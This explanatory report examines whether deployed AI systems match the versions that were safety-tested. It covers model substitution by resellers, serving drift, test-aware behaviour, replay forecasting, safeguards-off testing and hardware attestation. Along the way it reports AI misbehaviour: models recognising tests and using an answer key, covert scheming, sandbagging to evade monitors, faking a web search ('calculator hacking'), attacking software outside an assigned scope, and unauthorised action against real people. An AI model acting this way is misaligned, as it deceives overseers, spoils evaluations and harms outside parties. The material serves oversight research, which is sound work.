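The strongest evidence of outright substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three resellers between September and December 2025. They used fingerprinting to guess each model's identity from its responses to set questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the responses suggested a different model from the one advertised. Three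 more endpoints appeared to have the right model, but their responses were unusually far from those of the official version. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

A failed fingerprint check does not prove fraud. In trials on endpoints whose contents the researchers knew, the method was right 96% of the time. On the resellers' endpoints, whose contents no outsider knew, a second statistical test agreed with it in 40 of 54 comparisons. Some of the apparent substitutions were upgrades. For example, two resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

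Models that passed the check did not always behave like the official versions. The check correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the resold model answered only about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official service. Under one kind of attack, the resold version was less harmful than the official one. A model that passes the check could therefore be either more or less safe than the one tested.

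Most people will never use such a reseller, but evaluators sometimes do. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. In those studies, the mismatch may have arisen during testing, with researchers publishing results about a model they never tested.

Ordinary commercial hosts did much better in an October 2026 audit. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) checked 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, each advertised as serving one of 13 open models, and found that 92 gave answers closest to those of the advertised model. One of the four exceptions was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but was apparently Google's Gemma 4. Its answers resembled Gemma's, it identified itself as Gemma in two of three attempts, and the host billed for exactly the number of input tokens (units of text) that Gemma would have used. The host replied that it was serving the official Llama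 model but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared from the marketplace.

Another exception was probably the right model with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the last two, one of which was on the developer Mistral's own service.

Only one endpoint in 96 was wrong, but someone using Llama 4 Maverick through OpenRouter's default setting had a far higher chance of getting a different model. Customers often use this setting, which lets OpenRouter choose the host. On the day of the audit, four of ten such calls to that model came back with Gemma's token counts.

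Smaller differences were also common. Parikh found that 22 of the 96 endpoints, including the four exceptions, differed detectably from other hosts of the same model. For example, hosts had chosen different reasoning settings. Also, 19 endpoints billed for more input than other endpoints for the same model, which suggests added text or a different template for formatting the conversation.

Whether the serving software affects safety depends on the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested identical weights on six widely used serving programs. The share of attacks that got past one small DeepSeek model's safety training varied by 8.9 percentage points across the programs, while a small Llama model consistently resisted the attacks.

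A quick quality check would not reliably reveal the differences either. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that most hosts of a given model did about equally well on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, but some matched the others on one test and scored far lower on another. A host that matches the official model on mathematics could still differ from it on refusals.

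### How often a served model changes

For more than four months of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent an hourly one-letter request to endpoints run by ten providers and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to its possible next words. They identified 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that average rate, about 35% of endpoints would change at least once in six months, the interval at which several company policies call for new assessments.

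The rate varied between hosts. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while the researchers detected none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is some reassurance about OpenAI, but its endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, and detecting no changes in that time is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 0.43 per endpoint per year.

The count could be too low or too high. The researchers set a high bar for a suspected change and looked only at the first word of an answer, so they will have missed some updates, such as a filter that acts only on dangerous requests. But some of the changes they found may have been harmless, and one was probably a superficial change to how the software splits up text. No provider confirmed a cause. Two of the hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The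 method works only on services that reveal these probabilities, which were 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter.

Other changes are public. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek's changelog records ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. But a safety report that refers only to "deepseek-chat", without a date, could be about any of them.

### Why no one can give a rate for the industry

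Parikh also cites two earlier surveys of hosted models, and the published figures range from about 4% to almost half.

| What researchers examined | What counted as a difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama endpoints (earlier survey cited by Parikh) | Answers statistically different from those of Meta's weights | 11 of 31 |
| Open-model endpoints on OpenRouter (earlier survey cited by Parikh) | Token counts that do not fit the official template | 44% of 75 |
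| Endpoints at three unofficial resellers (Zhang and colleagues) | Fingerprint closest to another model | 11 of 24 |
| Endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter (Parikh) | Answers closest to another model | 4 of 96 |
| The same OpenRouter endpoints (Parikh) | Answers detectably different from other hosts' | 22 of 96 |
| Endpoints followed over time (Chauvin and colleagues) | Sudden shift in word probabilities | 0.86 per endpoint per year |

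These results can't be meaningfully averaged. A host that adds a sentence to the prompt counts as different in some rows and as a match in others. The researchers also chose endpoints that were popular, accessible or suited to their method, and weighted them equally regardless of how many people used each one.

The samples also lean heavily towards open models hosted by other companies, which outsiders can compare with other hosts' versions or with the published weights. The policies and laws that make permissions depend on evaluations mainly concern the most capable closed models, for which outsiders have no reference copy. Low rates among careful hosts of open models are therefore weak evidence of how often a developer changes its own closed system, and high rates among resellers are even weaker evidence.

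None of these surveys compared a deployed system with the exact system its developer had tested for safety. They compared one host with another, a reseller with the official service, or the same endpoint at different times. The surveys show that systems with the same name can differ, sometimes enough to change a safety conclusion. The worked example earlier assumed a 30% chance that people were using a replacement for the tested system. That number was invented, and none of the surveys' figures can replace it. A developer could calculate the true figure for its own models from its records of what it tested and served, but none of the companies in these studies has published one.

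## Can the same system act differently in testing and in use?

Even if Heron's laboratory released the system it tested in May, with the same weights, prompt and filters, users could still see behaviour that did not appear in the test. For example, in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and fully applied the pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Customers bought the same car that had been certified, so a part-by-part comparison would have found no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap between test and road emissions by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

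Volkswagen sold the same kind of car that was tested, but the cars behaved differently on the road. An AI system can also behave differently in use because it responds to signs of a test, because evaluators deliberately changed its safeguards, or because use itself changes how it behaves.

### Signs of a test

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently during emissions tests. A language model can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because its answer depends on all the text it receives, and the text of a test often looks unlike anything an ordinary user would write.

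*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects published evidence that the same system can act differently in testing and in use. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-research benchmark from the style of its questions, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic's researchers also examined a model's internal activity and found signs consistent with recognising a test on about 26% of the problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. These signs don't show that the model acted differently as a result. An experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gives more direct evidence of a change in behaviour. They trained a model not to scheme, which reduced its covert behaviour but also made it more aware of its situation. Covert behaviour rose when they suppressed the model's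 reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced such reasoning. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to have depended on the model treating its situation as a test.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap the *Evaluation Differential* (ED). For any one behaviour, it is the rate in testing minus the rate in use:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Both rates have to come from the same tasks, presented once in a setting that resembles a test and once in one that resembles ordinary use. Suppose a rule allows release if a model schemes in no more than 10% of cases, and a model passes by scheming in 5% of tests. If it schemes in 25% of comparable cases in use, ED is 5% − 25%, or −20 percentage points, and the released model schemes at two and a half times the permitted rate.

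Vishwarupe and colleagues claim only that the surroundings of a test influence how models behave, not that models are aware in any philosophical sense. Models may behave differently for reasons other than recognising the test. The paper cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute that found a 24-point difference in flattery, on the institute's own scale, between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways.

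Neither running more tests of the same kind nor averaging over mixed conditions will reveal the gap. Suppose model A misbehaves in every test-like case and never in ordinary use, while model B misbehaves half the time in both. The average over equal numbers of test-like and ordinary cases is 50% for both models, although ED is 100 points for A and zero for B.

How a gap affects a result depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A fail often supports a claim that something can happen, such as "this model can deceive its users", and a single genuine case establishes that wherever it occurred. A pass usually supports a claim that a rate in use stays below a limit, and a negative ED can make that claim false. The danger is greatest for behaviours that a system might suppress under test, such as deception or hiding an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers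 pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Because the researchers set up those conditions, this is evidence that Astra can hide an ability, but not that it does so unprompted.

A failed test can also mislead if the model behaved worse because it treated the scenario as a game. ED is then positive, and the rate in the test overstates the rate in use.

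Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit to find out which safety claims still hold outside the test. The auditor first writes the claim in measurable form, then builds a realistic version of each task and asks independent raters whether they can tell it from the test version. The auditor then runs both versions on the same model and removes suspicious features one at a time to see which of them change the behaviour. The report sets the original claim beside a narrower one that the evidence supports. If nobody can build a realistic version, the auditor records the gap as undetermined and treats the claim as weakened.

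So far this is a proposal with three worked examples, all based on public reports, and none includes a measured ED for a deployed model. The audit also depends heavily on how well the realistic version imitates ordinary use. If the imitation is poor, the auditor will only measure the difference between two kinds of test.

### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can get realistic test material from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the largest trial of this idea. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. A candidate model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share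 of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Once the candidate was in use, they ran the same graders on its real conversations and compared the rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

To see how test-like each kind of material was, the researchers gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and for reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor it.

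| Material | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned being tested | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.89–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.06% |

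The "judged to be a test" column is the most striking but the least worrying, because the copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model that can identify an exam when asked may not answer it any differently. The remarks in the model's own reasoning are better evidence, and they were roughly 70 to 1,500 times as common in the tests for scheming and cheating as in real conversations. Replayed conversations came close to real ones on all three measures. But in this comparison GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from the period when it was itself in use. Replayed conversations might look less natural to a new model that has to continue from its predecessor's replies.

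Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual method, which tests models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

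Replay forecasts did less well against a simple baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the baseline, but anyone deciding on a release needs to know how much replay adds to what they already know from the old model's rates.

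The worst replay forecast was for a habit the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11, so they had forecast a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled. If a release rule had set the limit at 10 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed and then exceeded the limit in use. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the software that ran the replays and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. If they are right, better engineering can remove much of the error.

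The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes. However, they had improved the method after the model's release, so these were not quite pre-deployment forecasts. They later reported correcting errors in the figures for both rival methods, and the corrections made replay look less impressive.

Replay is also unlikely to catch rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Few ordinary conversations involve determined attackers, and old conversations cannot show how people will use a new ability. The study left out business customers, programmers using the API and any conversation with an attached file. Replay can therefore support claims about common misbehaviour in ordinary use, but a developer still needs hostile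 tests for the rest.

Systems that use tools are harder to replay, because they may read files or send messages whose results depend on the state of the outside world at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another model invent the tools' responses, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. When a third model tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

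OpenAI has since used the approach for a release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares the two models under the same conditions, which is easier to get right than forecasting how often either model will misbehave in use.

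Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The method is still accurate enough to find large problems, but probably not to decide close cases.

### Tests with the safeguards off and on

Evaluators sometimes deliberately test a configuration that differs from the released one. A test with the safeguards off measures what the model itself can do or tends to do. That is the relevant measure if someone steals the weights, if someone finds a way around the filters, or if the developer publishes the weights. A test with the safeguards on measures how much of that an ordinary customer, or a determined attacker with a customer's access, can obtain.

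*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why evaluators need to test both what a model knows and what it refuses to do. The researchers measured four models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to set off the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%, a difference that a test of knowledge alone would have missed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% but scored only 45% on knowledge, so a test of refusals alone would not have shown that o1 would be far more useful to anyone who got past its safeguards. These are old models, and the researchers had to estimate knowledge indirectly because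 they had no access to versions without safeguards, but the reason for running both tests does not depend on these particular scores.

On 28 September 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra, conducted before the model's public release. The test ran in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off. Astra sometimes attacked software outside its assignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra carried an attack of this kind through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still made such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

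This is a serious finding about the model, but customers should not expect a rate of 29.2%, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. If the safeguards stopped 95% of such attacks, about 1.5% of similar runs would still end in an attack, and if they stopped half, nearly 15% would. Finding out which is closer would require testing the model with the safeguards on.

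The model may also have behaved differently after noticing that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI named as its main limitation. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Such awareness could lower or raise the rate, since a model might be more careful when observed or more reckless with targets it believes are imaginary. AISI concluded only that it was possible the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. That possibility is hard to dismiss after the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

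The same issue returned in December with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the model took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, again with its safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter protections. Those protections do affect what customers can do with the model, but they would not remove the ability AISI measured. A better reason for caution about the result is that the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier starting position than AISI intended.

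For general release through an app, a developer needs test results both with the safeguards off and with them on. A pass with the safeguards off would be enough if it were conclusive, but a pass seldom rules out an ability. A pass with the safeguards on covers only those safeguards and the attacks that testers tried, and it does not show how much harm would follow if the safeguards failed. If the system fails with the safeguards off, the developer can use that result to judge how strong they have to be. A failure with them on shows that they are not yet strong enough. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should base its decision on the result with the safeguards off.

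Testing the complete product can also reveal faults that no test of the bare model would find. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre found two security flaws but at first thought them useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

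Testing a model with its safeguards off is itself risky, so an evaluator who removes the developer's safeguards has to supply its own. In July 2026, during an AISI cyber test with filters disabled and access to the open internet, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI said that it disables filters to bring out a model's underlying abilities, and that the public does not receive models without them.

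Readers also need to know which configuration produced each score. In separate sections, OpenAI's card for Astra reports resistance to harmful requests, measured without the production safeguards, and safety for users under 18, measured with the relevant protections in place. OpenAI labels both, but anyone who quotes a score without its label could easily apply it to the wrong system.

### When use changes the system

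A first-time user of Heron gets a system close to the one the laboratory tested. After six months, Heron may be using stored notes about that person, continuing a conversation hundreds of messages long, and calling tools that did not exist in May. The weights are the same, but the model now receives very different text, so it may behave differently.

A system that passed its evaluation can still fail in use if someone simply keeps trying. OpenAI tested Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts. This standard is hard to meet. If Heron had a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, it would have only about a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row (0.99^100).

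New tools can change what the same weights are able to do. On 29 September 2026, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that works for days can reach situations that a test of separate conversations does not cover. OpenAI was right to provide separate safety information for the new product even though the model had already been evaluated.

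Users also change what they ask for. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that the rates typically varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. OpenAI also edited system prompts during those periods, so changing use may explain only part of the variation. Still, a rate measured in one month may not hold in the next, even without a new model.

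In all these cases, a pass covers only the conditions the evaluator tried. A fail is more likely to hold in use, because adding memory or tools rarely removes an ability. Evaluators can test with the memory already filled, the conversation already long and the intended tools connected. They need not do this for every claim. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour.

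Learning after release would be a bigger problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes it from memory. A system with memory looks up stored information while its weights stay fixed, so an engineer can delete a harmful document. A continually learning system adjusts its weights in response to its users, and nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from those weights.

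The Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to write malicious software when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it and no engineer decides to update it. It might also learn break-in techniques from the security experts it helps. The passing result would then no longer describe the assistant in use. A failing result could also become outdated, since networks can lose old knowledge as they learn, but developers work to prevent this.

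Running current tests more often would not be enough to keep up with the system's changes, because the system might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. An evaluator could avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it. The Initiative also suggests limits on how far a system may drift from its evaluated state, logs of what it has learned, and designs that separate the parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. It considers none of these fully developed. Developers have some time to work on them, since in January 2026 the Initiative judged that continual learning had not reached the leading models at scale and was probably still some way off.

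## Can outsiders verify that the system in use is the one tested?

Someone using Heron in June has only the laboratory's word for which version they are getting. An outsider can look for better evidence in the machines that run Heron if the laboratory cooperates, or in Heron's answers if it does not. Evidence from the machines is much stronger, but few services offer it yet.

### Hashes, enclaves and signed reports

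A *cryptographic hash* is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula calculates from a file, whether the file holds a single sentence or a full set of weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. Even a tiny change to the file produces an unrelated hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and with a full stop at the end it begins ef537f25. An evaluator who recorded the hash of Heron's weights in May could check a June copy against it, and could publish the hash without revealing the weights.

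The laboratory could still publish the hash of the May file while serving the June one, so the user needs evidence that the machine answering has loaded the right file. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is meant to provide that evidence. It is a part of a computer that the processor seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software the enclave starts with.

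*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check the measurement. The user sends the enclave a random number, and the processor returns a report containing the measurement and that number, signed with the chip's secret key. As Bicakci (2026) explains in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, the user then confirms that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement matches an approved value, and that the random number is the one just sent. Without the random number, a dishonest operator could replay an old report from when the machine was running the right software.

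Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried these checks on a security chip emulated in software, with a stand-in value for the model. The verifier accepted the approved state, rejected a changed model measurement, and rejected a replayed report as out of date. The trial shows that the checks work together, but not that real hardware resists attack.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

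*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applied this technique to safety tests. Its design assumes that none of the parties trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer cannot train on them, and both use a cloud computer that neither controls.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
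2. An enclave starts from a publicly available software image, creates a pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation of the image and its public key. The developer and the auditor each check this before sending anything.
3. The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test program and questions, all encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave hashes what it has received, runs the test, and releases a single overall result.
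5. The processor signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, program and questions. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record built so that nobody can quietly alter past entries.
6. When the developer later wants to serve the model, a new enclave fetches the statement from the log, loads the model and hashes it. If the hash differs from the audited one, the enclave stops.
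7. The user checks the new enclave's attestation before sending a prompt. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

If Heron's laboratory tried to load the June weights at the sixth step, the enclave would not run them. The design would block the wrong checkpoint whether an engineer loaded it by mistake or the company loaded it on purpose.

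The prototype ran a small Llama model, with eight billion parameters, in Amazon's enclaves. It answered 500 prompts on each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. These enclaves use ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run language models, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. A 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes instead of two and a half seconds. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the graphics chip, and the enclave roughly doubles that.)

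Most of this cost comes from the processor, not from attestation. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cost perhaps five times as much as normal service. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured a smaller overhead in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one such chip, Nvidia's H100. The enclave reduced the chip's total output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time and by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial service works.

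Users still have to trust the maker of the secure hardware. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and rents out the machine. Auditors could repeat the test on several makers' hardware and let each party decide whose signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the questions. Researchers have broken enclaves by observing patterns in encrypted memory, sending malicious interrupts and tampering with memory modules. The measurement covers the enclave's software image, so users can at least stop accepting a software version once someone finds a vulnerability in it.

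An optional step in the design weakens the guarantee. Because enclaves may be too small for a large model, the developer can have the audit run on a compressed copy and then serve the full model, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. The statement proves the copy's origin but not that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed model on the graphics chip answered 58.9%, though part of the gap arose because the two setups allowed different amounts of text. If the questions had been about weapons, the audit would have understated the ability of the model people were using.

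### A manifest for the whole served system

The signed statement in Attestable Audits names the model, the test program and the questions. A *manifest* can list a hash for each of the other parts that matter in Heron's served system. Suppose Heron's system prompt in May includes "Never give instructions for growing pathogens", and in June an engineer changes "Never" to "Rarely". The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

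| Component | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Serving code | 03ab | 03ab |
| System prompt | 91f4 | **c26d** |
| Filter | e850 | e850 |
| Tool list | 4b97 | 4b97 |
| Whole manifest | a6d2 | **1f83** |

The bottom row is the hash of the five rows above it. One new word in the prompt changes the prompt's hash and therefore the manifest's hash, so a user can detect the change by comparing the manifest's hash alone. A user who compared only the weights would find no difference. Comparing weights would probably also have missed the cause of the Grok incidents of 2025, when xAI's chatbot changed its behaviour because someone had edited its instructions.

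The manifest shows which part changed without revealing its contents. An outsider could try to guess a short prompt by hashing likely wordings, but the laboratory can prevent this by adding random characters to the prompt before hashing it. The manifest does not show how much the change matters, because correcting a spelling mistake and disabling a filter both produce a mismatch.

The laboratory also has to decide what to include in the manifest. If the prompt contains today's date, the laboratory should hash the template and the code that fills in the date. If it sends easy questions to a smaller model, the manifest needs that model's weights and the routing software. The manifest cannot cover some inputs, such as the web pages that a search tool will return next week. Every listed part has to run inside an attested machine. If Heron's filter runs on an unattested server, its hash in the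 manifest shows only which filter the laboratory meant to use.

### A register of approved configurations

A rule requiring an exact match with the May version would block all updates to Heron, including security fixes. Allowing legitimate updates therefore requires a register, a list of the manifests that users may accept. Sokolov describes a standard architecture for attestation in which a verifier, separate from the operator, compares each machine's report with "reference values". The register would supply those values. Each entry could also record which evaluation supports the configuration, any conditions on its use, and when the approval expires.

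Suppose the laboratory discovers that its filter leaks. It builds a better one, runs the tests required for that kind of change, and submits the new manifest with the results. The keeper of the register adds an entry, and both configurations pass for a day or so while the servers switch over. Then the keeper withdraws the old entry. Otherwise, the laboratory could go back to the leaky filter, perhaps to save money, and every user's check would still succeed.

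The list of approved configurations can grow quickly. Three system prompts, four filters and five tool lists make 60 configurations for one set of weights. Approving the parts separately would take twelve entries, but this works only if every combination of approved parts is safe. A mild filter that is adequate with a strict prompt might be inadequate with a lax one.

If the laboratory alone keeps the register, attestation proves only that it is running something it has approved itself. An independent keeper would need the expertise and staff to judge quickly which updates leave an old evaluation valid. The register should also be public, so that nobody can show one list to the auditor and another to users.

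### How much of this is available now

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how governments that distrust each other could check each other's evaluations. They proposed confirming that the enclave holds the same code and weights during evaluation and deployment. They expected minimal versions to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

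They also raise the problem of undeclared machines. An attestation covers only the machine that produced it, so it cannot show that the laboratory has no other servers running something else. This matters little to an individual user, who can check the machine that is answering, but a great deal to a regulator whose rule covers every copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely.

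Two taxonomies from 2026 by the same engineer give more recent estimates. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Ansari judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments could rely on it against determined adversaries. Attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's earlier enclaves, and protection on the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, whereas large models need many. Ansari took the one-chip limit from an earlier report. According to that report, Nvidia planned to remove the limit in its next generation of chips, so it may be out of date.

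*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) covers running models instead of training them. Ansari is more optimistic, rating attested answers as "near-term", or roughly two to three years away. According to documentation from 22 May 2026, none of the four services Ansari surveyed (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) offered customers attestation for a model's answers. Google and Amazon already sell enclaves for customers' own software, so Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions, not missing technology.

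The survey left out Microsoft's Azure because Azure's OpenAI service mostly repackages OpenAI's models, but this may have excluded the best example. Bicakci reports that a Microsoft service runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. The policy resembles a register, although Microsoft itself maintains it.

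Ansari rates *zero-knowledge proofs* as further off. With them, a laboratory could prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip maker. Producing such a proof for a leading model currently takes orders of magnitude more computation than is practical for a commercial service. These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms in the September taxonomy, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two.

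*AEX* (2026) proposes a lighter measure for marketplaces that pass requests between companies. Signed records would tie each request to its answer, so a customer could often tell when a company in the middle had altered either one. The records do not prove which weights produced the answer or rule out a hidden prompt, and if the company that signs them is dishonest, they prove only that it signed.

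### Comparing answers

When a service offers no attestation, an outsider can send the same requests to two systems and compare the answers. A *two-sample test* checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) developed the version used in the Llama survey mentioned earlier.

In their simulations, they took 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers to each prompt from both systems. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated a distance between systems A and B:

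distance = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

Suppose answers of 50 tokens match at 20 positions on average when both come from A, at 20 when both come from B, and at 15 when one comes from each. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10, whereas two identical systems would give a distance near zero. To find out whether 10 is large, the tester can randomly shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the distance is at least 10. If that happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

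With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed and watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. Auditing a commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar. The test also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the new training data was code and the prompts were unrelated to it. It would probably detect Heron's extra month of scientific training.

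To run it, however, the tester needs genuine answers from the May version. Anyone can generate these for an open model by downloading the weights, but only the laboratory has the May version of Heron. An outsider who starts in June can compare June's answers with July's, but not with May's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes another method with the same limitation, since it needs a local copy of the authentic model. An evaluator with access before release could save May's answers to a secret set of prompts and send the same prompts again in June. The comparison would be most useful if the evaluator had tested Heron with the system prompt and filters planned for the public version.

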